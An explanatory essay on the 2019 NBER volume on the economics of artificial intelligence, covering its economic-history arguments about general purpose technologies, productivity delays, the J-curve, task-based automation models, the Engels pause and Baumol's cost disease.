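# The NBER volume "The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda" (2019) and its use of economic history

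## The 2017 conference, the 2019 volume and the ideas it started from

In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, economists explore how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect growth, jobs, markets and economics itself. The collection grew out of a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation in the United States, held in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb organised the conference and edited the book, which the University of Chicago Press published in May 2019. In their acknowledgments, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) list the Sloan Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Creative Destruction Lab, a University of Toronto programme, as funders.

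The organisers wanted a research agenda more than results. They asked their guests to think back to 1995, just before the internet began to transform industries, and to imagine what research would have looked like if leading economists had met then to plan it. The Toronto conference was meant to do this for AI, with 30 economists looking 20 years ahead. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb admit in the volume's *Introduction* that economists had little work on AI itself to build on. The existing work was on older technologies such as factory robots. Firms had barely begun to use AI, so an author could either write pure theory or reason from past events. This is a large part of why the volume contains so much economic history.

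The book has an introduction and 24 chapters in four parts. Part I (six chapters) treats AI as a general purpose technology, a term explained below. Part II, the longest with nine chapters, is about growth, jobs and inequality. Part III (five chapters) is about regulation, covering competition, privacy, trade and legal liability. Part IV (four chapters) is about how AI will change the practice of economics, from statistical methods to the design of markets. Several chapters include a short comment by another economist. The contents differ somewhat from the papers presented in Toronto. NBER's programme for *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) has no paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose chapter on automation is central to Part II. David Autor presented a paper on productivity and employment that is not in the book.

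"AI" in these chapters mostly means machine learning as it stood in 2017. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as prediction in the statistical sense, in which a program uses the information it has to fill in information it lacks. With enough examples, it can learn to label new photographs or estimate who will repay a loan. The authors' examples are systems that recognised images, transcribed speech, translated text or spotted skin cancer. Large language models were not yet an everyday tool, and ChatGPT appeared three and a half years after the book. Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, spoke at a dinner panel, and some participants left persuaded that machines might one day do everything people do. The editors thought the possibility worth exploring whether it was decades away, a millennium away or never going to happen. But no chapter is mainly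 about general AI, meaning a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence in every area.

### What makes a technology "general purpose"

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 article. They set three criteria. The technology must be pervasive, so that most sectors of the economy can use it. It must keep improving. And it must spawn complementary innovations, that is, inventions elsewhere in the economy that depend on it and make it more useful in turn. A zip fastener turns up in most wardrobes and meets none of this in any interesting way, because no industry reorganised itself around the zip. (Economists shortened the term to "GPT" long before anyone used those letters for a language model, which makes some of the chapter titles confusing today.)

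The steam engine is the standard example. It was first used to pump water out of mines and eventually became pervasive, spreading to factories, ships and railways, though nobody could have predicted this at the start. It also kept improving. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 worked by atmospheric pressure, James Watt greatly improved on it later in the century, and high-pressure engines became widespread only after 1850. The complementary innovations mattered most. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson 2019), the book's first chapter, lists better factory machinery, steamships and railways, which in turn made possible mass marketing and companies with hundreds of thousands of employees. Standard time was another such innovation, since railways needed it to run to a timetable.

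The economic historian Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated how much steam added to British growth and found that it contributed little before 1830. Its effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention, and even then its contribution to annual growth was modest compared with that of computers and communications technology. So a technology can pass all three tests and still have almost no effect on economic statistics for a couple of generations.

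This makes the label awkward to apply early. The three criteria are easy to check for steam in hindsight, but applying them to machine learning in 2017 partly meant forecasting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the label in a section heading but more cautiously call machine learning "a candidate" in the text.

### Productivity and the Solow paradox

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. If a bakery bakes 400 loaves in 40 hours of work, its labour productivity is ten loaves an hour. Over long periods, a country's living standards depend on labour productivity more than on anything else, because people can consume more per hour of work only if they produce more per hour.

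The bakery might get to twelve loaves an hour because the owner bought a second oven. Or somebody might have found a better way to run the old one. Economists try to separate the two cases with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. In its simplest form the sum is:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours)

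Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points of TFP growth. Labour productivity rises by 2%, with about 1.3 points coming from TFP and 0.7 from the additional equipment available for each hour of work. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as this remainder, which Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance". It includes the effects of new technology and better management as well as errors in the data.

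New technology ought to raise both numbers. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for work on growth, remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the Solow paradox. Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts later compared computers with steam and electricity. He concluded that the contribution of computers had already been relatively large before 1995, and that the real puzzle was why economists had expected a larger effect sooner.

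By 2017 the paradox seemed to be back. On ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled pictures used to test image recognition, the error rate of the best systems fell from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, compared with about 5% for people. The error rate for speech recognition on a standard set of recordings fell from 8.5% to 5.5% in a single year. Investors responded by putting over $5 billion into private AI companies in 2016, up from $589 million in 2012.

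Yet US labour productivity, which had grown by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, grew by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the earlier rate but takes more than 50 at the later one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who assembled these figures, found a similar slowdown in 28 of 29 other developed economies. It remains in nearly all of them even if one leaves out the growth rates for 2008 and 2009, so the financial crisis alone does not explain it. The US Congressional Budget Office had cut its ten-year forecast of labour productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 1.5%.

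The two sets of numbers contradict each other less than they seem to. A lower error rate on photographs shows what a program can do in a test, while output per hour depends on what millions of firms have installed and learned to use. Still, anyone who expected AI to make the economy much more productive had to explain why this was not happening yet, and skeptics had an obvious explanation.

### Gordon's pessimism and Mokyr's reply

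Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had supplied that explanation at length in the 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. The shorter version is Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*. Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970, by 1.75% between 1970 and 2006, and by just under 1% in the decade after that. (Gordon counts the whole economy and cuts the years differently, so the numbers do not line up exactly with those above.)

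On this account, the half-century after 1920 was special because people had recently invented electric power, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, running water, and modern chemicals and medicines. Many of the resulting changes could happen only once, such as the population's move from the country to the city and the change from freezing or sweltering indoor temperatures to comfortable ones all year round. Travel sped up from the pace of horses and sailing ships to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and has hardly sped up since.

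Computers also boosted growth, but Gordon dates the boost to a single decade, 1996 to 2006. By the end of that decade, offices had replaced typists, card files and paper catalogues, and Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had taken roughly their present form. Construction, mining, transport, schools and hospitals had changed much less. Slower gains in education, among other things, also pulled growth down. Average years of schooling rose by 0.8% a year from 1915 to 1980 but by 0.3% a year afterwards, because the expansion of high school to everyone could not be repeated. Gordon argues that digital technology has matured and that further inventions add less than they used to, not that everything useful has been invented. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) calls the effect of AI and robots "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" because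 they were replacing workers slowly and only in a minority of industries.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, answered Gordon in Toronto. His paper is not in the volume; it was published in 2018 in *Explorations in Economic History*, alongside Gordon's. Traces of it appear in chapter 6 of the book, which Trajtenberg, the discussant of Mokyr's talk, wrote as a follow-up.

Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, starts by observing that economies barely grew for some 97% of recorded history. One reason was that people did not know why their techniques worked. They made iron without metallurgy and practised medicine without microbiology, so improvements came by luck or slow tinkering and eventually ran out. From the eighteenth century on, science and technology began to feed each other. Steam engines led physicists to study heat, and better instruments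 let scientists see things nobody had been able to see before. X-ray crystallography, for example, revealed the structure of DNA and figured in 29 other Nobel-winning projects. Mokyr's case for the future rests on this loop. He argues that fast computers and lasers are more powerful research tools than earlier scientists ever had, and that they will lead to inventions in fields that have nothing to do with computing. Gordon's list of one-time-only inventions does not really counter this argument, because it covers what has already been invented and Mokyr is writing about what better tools will make possible.

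Mokyr counted AI among the new research tools and thought it might become the world's most effective research assistant, though never the best researcher. AI also seemed, along with gene editing, to qualify as a general purpose technology, in which case the slowdown was probably temporary. Mokyr remarks that an observer of British steam power in 1775 could have dismissed it in the same terms that Gordon used for the new technologies. This is a fair warning against dismissing a technology early, but it is weak evidence that any particular technology will succeed, because technologies that later disappointed would have looked much the same in 1775 as the steam engine did.

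Mokyr also distrusts TFP as a measure, and accuses economists of "TFP-fetishism". Statisticians designed gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, for an economy of wheat and steel, and it is a poor measure of free online services or better diagnoses. In one example, a power company replaces a coal plant with a wind farm, which raises the cost of its electricity from 15 to 15.5 cents a unit. Measured TFP falls by about 3%, although the company has stopped damaging the climate.

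GDP has always missed things, including much of the benefit of electric light, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the error has grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, using different methods and data, which found that mismeasurement was not the main cause. Mokyr replies that the hard-to-measure sectors have become a larger part of the economy; health care rose from 13.1% of American GDP in 1995 to 17.1% in 2014. This makes it plausible that the error has grown, but doesn't show that it grew enough to account for the lost growth.

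Gordon also challenged Mokyr's broader claim that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the American Civil War. He took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years. Productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1865, so fitting the same change into a third of the time would require growth of 6% a year, more than twice the rate of the best half-century on record. The arithmetic is right, but Gordon chose the 50 years himself, and his calculation assumes that productivity statistics capture how much life has changed, which Mokyr denies.

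Mokyr does see danger in institutions. Corrupt rulers, wars and well-connected groups living off other people's work stopped growth many times before 1800 and could do it again in some countries.

### Two readings of the same history

Mokyr also argues that the pessimists contradict each other. Some feared that technological progress had slowed, others that machines would take everyone's job. They cannot both be right, because if machines did the work of millions, output per hour would rise sharply. This argument does not apply to Gordon, who consistently expected machines to replace workers slowly and productivity to rise slowly. But it raises the two questions that the authors put to economic history in the rest of the book: when the gains from a new technology arrive, and what happens to the people whose work it takes over.

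Contributors who ask mainly about the timing of AI's effects treat it as a general purpose technology, while those who ask mainly about workers treat it as the latest wave of automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the first approach and explain the productivity slowdown chiefly by the years firms need to reorganise around a general purpose technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the second, using a task-based model in which output comes from many tasks, each done by workers or by machines.

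The two views are compatible, and several authors use both. Steam was a general purpose technology that also took over the work of many people and horses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate how much AI could add to productivity by counting the jobs it might replace. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, they calculate, labour productivity in the private economy would rise by 1.7%. Trajtenberg (2017) had helped to define the general purpose technology two decades earlier, but *AI as the next GPT* is mostly about the workers who stand to lose their jobs to one.

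## The first view: AI is a general purpose technology whose gains come late

Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations for why productivity was growing slowly while AI was improving quickly. One was that hopes for AI were false, as they had been for some earlier technologies. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and people had been predicting for sixty years that fusion energy was twenty years away. AI had disappointed before, too. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that machine learning might also disappoint but thought it far too early to assume so.

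Mismeasurement was another candidate, but the four studies mentioned earlier had persuaded the authors that it was not the main cause.

Or perhaps the gains were real but went to a few firms, which wasted much of them competing for a larger share. Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017 were targeting online advertisements and automated trading in financial markets, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. There was also some indirect evidence for this explanation, since the productivity gap between the best and average firms in the same industry had been widening and a few "superstar" firms were gaining market share. But gains can be unequal without being wasted, and the waste would have to be enormous to hide a major technology's gains from national statistics.

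Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson preferred the remaining explanation, delays in implementation. An economy needs time to build up enough of a new technology for it to matter, and more time to invent and install whatever else makes the technology useful. Meanwhile, investors can anticipate future gains, but statisticians can count only what firms have already produced, so optimists and pessimists can both be right. Reconciling the two groups does not make the explanation true, so the case for it depends on the historical evidence.

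### Evidence for a delay

The authors first tried to show that slow growth in the past does not imply slow growth in the future. Using American data from 1948 to 2016, they tested how well average productivity growth over ten years predicts growth over the next ten. For labour productivity, the R² was 0.009, so one decade's growth accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the next decade's. For TFP, it was 0.023. An extra percentage point of annual labour productivity growth in one decade was associated with less than a tenth of a point of extra annual growth in the next.

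This result weakens any forecast that simply extends the recent trend, but it is not a reason to expect an acceleration either. The evidence is also weaker than 50 observations would suggest, because they are overlapping ten-year averages from a period of less than 70 years, which contains only six or seven separate decades. The margin of error is wide enough that a moderate link between one decade and the next remains possible.

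The best-known case of delay is the electrification of American factories. In 1919, about 30 years after the shift to modern alternating current began, at least half of the country's factories still had no electricity. David and Wright (1999) explain the delay in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. In older factories, a central power source turned the machines through heavy shafts and belts. Owners at first kept this layout and used each electric motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. This left most of electricity's advantages unused, but it rarely paid to scrap a plant that still worked.

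In the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment, firms built new factories in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts. The walls no longer had to support the shafts, so factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings. Firms could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing TFP, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

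David and Wright attribute the gains only partly to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Regional power companies had cut their prices, and high schools were producing workers who could learn one new routine after another. British factories were electrifying too, but annual TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, so the same technology evidently did much more in the United States than in Britain.

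Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, which found that firms' investments in computers brought small productivity gains after one year and larger ones over longer periods, peaking after about seven years. The gains probably took time because the computers were only a small part of the expense. Firms that install large planning systems almost always spend several times as much on training and redesigning their work as on the hardware and software. This study is probably the chapter's best evidence, because it compares many firms rather than relying on a single country's history.

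Whole industries can take longer. Online shopping was already widely discussed in 1999, when it made up 0.2% of American retail sales, but its share was only approaching 10% almost two decades later.

"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" then compares American labour productivity from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and internal combustion engines were spreading, with labour productivity since 1970. Both periods began with about 25 years of slow growth. Growth then sped up for a decade, from 1915 to 1924 in the first period and from 1995 to 2004 in the second, before slowing again. In the earlier period it later recovered, reaching 2.7% a year between 1933 and 1940. AI might bring a similar second speed-up to the computer age, though the paper says that the earlier recovery doesn't guarantee one. That recovery also began at the bottom of the Great Depression, so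 some of it may have been the economy returning to normal.

### The productivity J-curve

Suppose a firm pays ten people to spend a year cleaning up its data and redesigning its work around a new AI system. Statisticians count their hours but see no extra output, so the firm's productivity seems to fall. But the firm has produced intangible capital, which means assets without physical form, such as better processes and trained staff. When these assets later help it produce more, statisticians see extra output but no extra capital, and productivity seems to jump. Measured productivity growth is therefore first too low and later too high. The authors call this pattern the J-curve, an analogy that the economist Larry Summers suggested.

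Their formula for the error is:

Measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rK ÷ Y) × growth of K − (zI ÷ Y) × growth of I

K is the stock of unmeasured capital and I is new investment in it. Y is measured output, r is the rental rate (what a unit of this capital earns in one period) and z is the price of a new unit. The first term is the output that statisticians wrongly credit to TFP instead of to the unmeasured capital. The second is the growth in unmeasured investment, which should count as output but doesn't.

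The chapter's appendix has figures for an imaginary economy in which z is 0.3 and r is 0.12. In period 2, investment rises from 15 to 80, the stock of hidden capital rises from 25 to 105, and output is 11,025:

(0.12 × 105 ÷ 11,025) × 320% − (0.3 × 80 ÷ 11,025) × 433% ≈ 0.37% − 0.94%

So measured TFP growth is about 0.6 percentage points too low. By period 7, investment is falling, from 220 to 140. The stock is still growing, from 955 to 1,095, and output is 14,071:

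(0.12 × 1,095 ÷ 14,071) × 15% − (0.3 × 140 ÷ 14,071) × (−36%) ≈ 0.14% + 0.11%

Measured growth is now about 0.25 points too high, or 0.2 using the rounded growth rates in the appendix. The overstatement peaks at about 0.3 points in period 6 and disappears by period 12, when investment stops and the stock no longer grows.

The arithmetic is right, but the size of the early dip depends heavily on the method. The formula comes from calculus and works for small changes, whereas investment in period 2 is more than five times its period 1 level. Using the actual changes in investment and capital instead of the growth rates reduces the error in period 2 from almost 0.6 points to 0.09, and gives an error of 0.29 in period 7. The measured rate is still too low at first and too high later, but the example is not a reliable guide to the depth of the curve.

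The chapter's one real-world example is self-driving vehicles, in which companies invested about $80 billion between 2014 and 2017 with almost no output to show for it. By the chapter's estimate, this could have lowered measured labour productivity by 0.1% a year. American productivity growth had fallen by 1.5 percentage points, so hidden investment of this kind explains little of the slowdown, and the argument has to rest mostly on real delays.

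### Two forecasts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used two examples to show that AI could matter a great deal once the delays were over. One is self-driving vehicles. With two million fewer drivers, 120 million private-sector workers could produce what 122 million produced before. This would raise labour productivity by 1.7% (122 ÷ 120 ≈ 1.017), or 0.17% a year if the change took ten years.

The other example is call centres, which employed about 2.2 million people. "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" suggests that speech recognition and question-answering software might handle 60 to 70% of calls, since most callers ask variations on a few basic questions. Cutting the workforce by 60% would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs and raise labour productivity by about 1%.

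Together the two changes would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year over a decade, so it would take five or six such pairs to make up for the slowdown. The authors expected many more uses of AI, and further gains as other industries adapted. For example, retailers might move to home delivery, and cities could build on land they now use for parking.

These calculations assume that the technology works and that firms adopt it. The paper considers the fall in the number of drivers plausible, given the technology's potential, but it puts no probability on either example and gives no starting date. It also cites a more cautious forecast by Levy, who expected the number of long-distance truck drivers to keep growing slightly until 2024. The calculations also assume that output stays the same while the displaced workers are subtracted from total employment. In practice most of them would look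 for other jobs, and if they ended up in less productive ones, the gain for the whole economy would be smaller.

### Doubts about the historical argument

The comparison uses only two curves, which is a very small sample. It also lines them up by matching 1915 with 1995, the years in which growth accelerated, so the accelerations were bound to coincide. David and Wright had warned against this kind of reasoning in 1999, when economists were comparing computers with electricity. They thought similar statistics in two periods were usually just a coincidence. History could show that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge had to come.

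A prediction of delayed gains is also hard to disprove if nobody says how long the delay should last. The gains from electricity took decades and those from steam took longer, so someone who still saw no gains from AI in 2040 could say it was too early to judge. The theory is easier to test on firms. If it is right, firms that have spent years reorganising around AI should outperform those that only bought it.

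American productivity growth slowed around 2005, years before the advances in machine learning that impressed the authors. Slow adoption of AI can therefore hardly explain why the slowdown began, though it may explain why AI had not yet ended it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* acknowledges that most attempts to transform a firm on this scale fail, and that among established firms, productivity gains at some are offset by losses at others. In her comment on the paper, the Harvard economist Rebecca Henderson (2019) agreed that firms would have to reorganise but expected AI to spread even more slowly than the paper predicts. The chief strategy officer of a very large accounting firm had told her that the firm planned to hire 75% fewer graduates within four to five years because AI could do much of the auditing. Henderson worried about those graduates, and about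 the millions of people who drive for a living. She thought society would need time to build up retraining and other support, and that without it a public backlash could hold AI back.

Some economic historians doubt that "general purpose technology" is a useful category. Alexander Field pointed out in 2011 that the cotton gin, which did only one job, arguably had a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect. He compared eleven published lists of general purpose technologies and found that only steam, electricity and information technology were on all of them. Even steam was slow to come into general use. In 1870, more than 150 years after Newcomen's engine, coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing still accounted for two thirds of British steam power.

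Electricity is the strongest historical case. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, tested it in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to manufacturing productivity. Electricity and productivity were strongly linked in the United States but not everywhere, and across 108 British industries in the early 1930s the link was moderate at best. One possible reason is that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for much of the period. Still, forecasts about AI based on American factories in the 1920s rely on the most favourable example.

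Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend the concept in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They define general purpose technologies by how they work and what they make possible, not by their effect on national statistics. This definition excludes the felt-tipped pen because it has many close substitutes, but includes lasers, even though they fitted into the existing economy so easily that they caused no great disruption. On this account, only the earliest models implied that a slowdown and a surge in productivity had to follow a new general purpose technology. This preserves the concept but does little to support Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because AI could be a general purpose technology without ever causing a surge.

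Crafts (2021) nevertheless accepted the comparison in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* and found that past technologies of this kind had large effects after a delay. Electricity's big effect in the United States came about 40 years after Thomas Edison began supplying power in New York in 1882. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts expected AI to be quicker because rich countries now spend more on research, have better capital markets and had already adopted computers faster than steam or electricity. If that is right, economists can use history to predict some delay but not its length.

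### Trajtenberg on the people who lose

Trajtenberg's chapter is mainly about the backlash that worried Henderson. He thought that AI might produce more losers than earlier technologies and that they would put up with less. In the past, new occupations replaced many of the old ones, but AI may be able to do much of the new work too. People also live longer, so someone who loses a job for good in their fifties may live another 25 to 30 years, and ageing societies already struggle to pay for pensions.

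The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, lived in a country where few people could vote, and they had little hope of changing their fate. Workers in today's democracies expect a share of economic growth and a say in how it comes about, a change Trajtenberg calls the "democratization of expectations".

Governments should therefore try to influence what kind of AI people invent. "Human-enhancing" innovations extend what workers can do, such as software that helps a doctor read scans. "Human-replacing" ones do the work themselves and often leave people with dull, badly paid jobs. The distinction is blurry, since software that helps one doctor read twice as many scans may also reduce the number of doctors a hospital needs. Trajtenberg was unsure whether policy could steer invention but thought it worth investigating.

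Trajtenberg also wanted to turn low-paid care work into a profession, as the United States had done with nursing. In 1946 nurses earned a third as much as women in the garment industry. By Trajtenberg's account, the Nurse Training Act of 1964 made nursing a profession that required a degree, after which nurses' pay, status and responsibilities rose. Carers of small children could follow the same path and use AI to test for learning disabilities. The example is encouraging, but the rise of one occupation over half a century does not show how much the law contributed.

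Trajtenberg concludes that AI need not cause mass unemployment, because gloomy predictions about new technologies have rarely come true. This conclusion fits poorly with the rest of his argument. The old predictions failed largely because people found new work, and his main reason for thinking AI is different is that machines may do the new work as well.

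## The second view: AI is the latest wave of automation

Trajtenberg leaves open whether people will keep finding new work as machines take over the work they do now. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) use their task-based model to identify what this depends on.

### The task-based model

Picture all the tasks behind a country's output, from ploughing to bookkeeping, in one long row. The row runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always one. People's advantage over machines grows along the row. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks between I and N. In the simplest version every task takes the same share of total spending. If machines are also the cheaper way to do everything up to I, workers' share of national income is simply their share of the tasks:

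Labour share = N − I

Suppose the row runs from 0 to 1 and machines do the tasks up to 0.4. Workers do the other 60% and earn 60% of national income. The average wage is then

Wage = (N − I) × output ÷ number of workers

When engineers raise I, workers lose tasks and demand for labour falls, which is the displacement effect. But firms automate to save money, and cheaper production makes the economy richer, so people buy more of everything, including what workers still make. This raises demand for labour in other tasks, which is the productivity effect.

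N can rise as well. Railways put coachmen out of work but created new jobs, such as signalman and ticket clerk. In the model, new tasks like these enter at the top of the row, where people are better than machines, and old ones drop out at the bottom. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the extra demand for labour from new tasks the reinstatement effect.

### What automation does to wages

If machines then take over a further 3% of all tasks while the amount of capital stays fixed, I rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.57. The labour share is then 5% smaller (0.03 ÷ 0.60), so wages would fall by about 5% if output stayed the same.

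Output rises, though, by an amount that depends on how much cheaper the machines are. For small changes, the effect on wages is roughly

Change in wage ≈ −(0.03 ÷ 0.60) + 0.03 × ln(labour cost ÷ machine cost)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the costs are those of doing the newly automated tasks. The two terms cancel when the logarithm equals 1 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.67, which means a cost ratio of about 5.3. So workers have to cost more than five times as much as machines in these tasks before automation stops lowering the average wage.

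| Labour cost ÷ machine cost | Gain in output, capital fixed | Change in wage, capital fixed | Change in wage once capital has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.3% | −4.7% | +0.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | −2.9% | +3.5% |
| 5.3 | 5.0% | 0 | +8.3% |
| 10 | 6.9% | +1.9% | +11.5% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology like that in the top row "so-so" automation. It hurts workers most because they lose as many tasks to a mediocre machine as to a brilliant one, while the savings are too small to create much demand for their labor elsewhere. A self-checkout till may be an example, since the shop saves a cashier's wages but the customer still has to scan the shopping.

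The last column shows what changes when capital can grow. Automation makes machines more profitable to own, so people invest in more of them. If investment continues until the return on capital falls back to its old level, the owners of capital gain nothing per machine and all the savings go to workers. Wages then rise even with so-so automation. In the top row, however, the capital stock would have to grow by roughly 13% first, which could take years. The labour share stays at 0.57 however much people invest, so workers earn higher wages but receive a smaller share of total income than before.

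Engineers can also improve machines in tasks that are already automated, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the deepening of automation. These improvements don't take tasks away from workers. If the machines doing the first 40% of tasks became 10% more productive, output and wages would both rise by about 4%.

In this model, only new tasks can raise the labour share again. If N rose from 1 to 1.03, the share would return to 0.60. This may happen slowly or not at all. Workers may lack the skills that new tasks require, and firms may automate too much and neglect other ways to raise productivity. Trajtenberg has a similar worry about "human-replacing" inventions.

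### Looms, reapers and the Engels pause

Acemoglu and Restrepo take much of their historical evidence from textiles and farming. Machines took over spinning and weaving during the Industrial Revolution, and in the nineteenth century horse-drawn reapers and threshing machines replaced workers who used sickles and flails. Many who left the land eventually found work in factories and offices, often in new occupations, but this could take a long time. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that the real wages of British cotton weavers did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of the country's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers. He later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

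The best-known evidence that this happened to workers in general is the Engels pause. Allen (2009) named it in *Engels’ pause* after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12% and did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled. But between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90%.

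These numbers look much like displacement followed by reinstatement, but Allen explains the recovery differently. New technology made capital scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Capitalists saved and invested their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow with productivity. This explanation is closer to the last column of the table than to new tasks. But labour's share was back at its old level by about 1900, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's simple model investment alone could not have restored it. We cannot tell from the wage figures which account of the recovery is right.

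Some historians doubt that there was much of a pause. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen believes, which would make workers the winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022) raises a more difficult objection in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*. Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but finds that wages measured against the prices of what employers sold grew about as fast as productivity. The two measures can differ when the goods workers buy, such as bread, rise in price faster than the goods they make, such as cloth. On Crafts's figures, labour's share of income changed little, and wages grew slowly mainly because technology was still improving slowly.

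Allen had tried to rule this out. He calculated that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841 even in current prices. But Crafts used newer data, and he advises economists to look elsewhere for an example of technology badly damaging labour's share. If Crafts is right, the pause is poor evidence for displacement across a whole economy. This objection applies less to the weavers' experience, because it concerns one trade whose work machines demonstrably took over.

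Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) have more detailed data for recent decades. In *Automation and New Tasks*, they attribute slower growth in American employment over the previous 30 years to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer the changes in tasks from industry statistics instead of observing them, so the result depends on the model being roughly right.

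In their chapter for the NBER volume, Acemoglu and Restrepo thought AI was unlikely to replace labour in nearly all tasks because it lacked complex reasoning and abstract problem-solving. They based this judgement on the technology of the time, not on their model. If machines could ever perform every task (I = N), the labour share in the model would be zero.

### Baumol's cost disease

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also see AI as the continuation of a process that began with the spinning jenny, but they are more interested in growth than in wages. They start from a puzzle in an older model by Joseph Zeira, in which

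Growth of output per person = growth of technology ÷ (1 − automated share of tasks)

If technology improves by 1% a year and machines do a third of all tasks, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If machines do half, it grows by 2%. Two centuries of automation should therefore have kept raising both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, but neither happened in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

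Acemoglu and Restrepo offer one possible answer, that people invented new tasks about as fast as they automated old ones. Aghion and colleagues offer another, based on Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. Activities that are essential but hard to improve therefore tend to take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

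How strong the disease is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Below one, the tasks are more like a left and a right shoe than like tea and coffee. Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If a and b are the amounts of each, then

Output = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. If a rises to 10 and b stays at 1, output rises only to 1.82, and if a rises to 100, output is 1.98. Even an unlimited amount of the first task can at most double output as long as the second is fixed. As the first task becomes more abundant, it becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls, from 50% when a is 1 to 9% when a is 10.

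This can protect workers as well as slow growth. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people do almost nothing, yet labour still earns about two thirds of national income because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. The outlook for workers is much worse in Acemoglu and Restrepo's simple version, which fixes each task's share of spending and so implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one. Much of the disagreement about labour's future is about the size of this elasticity.

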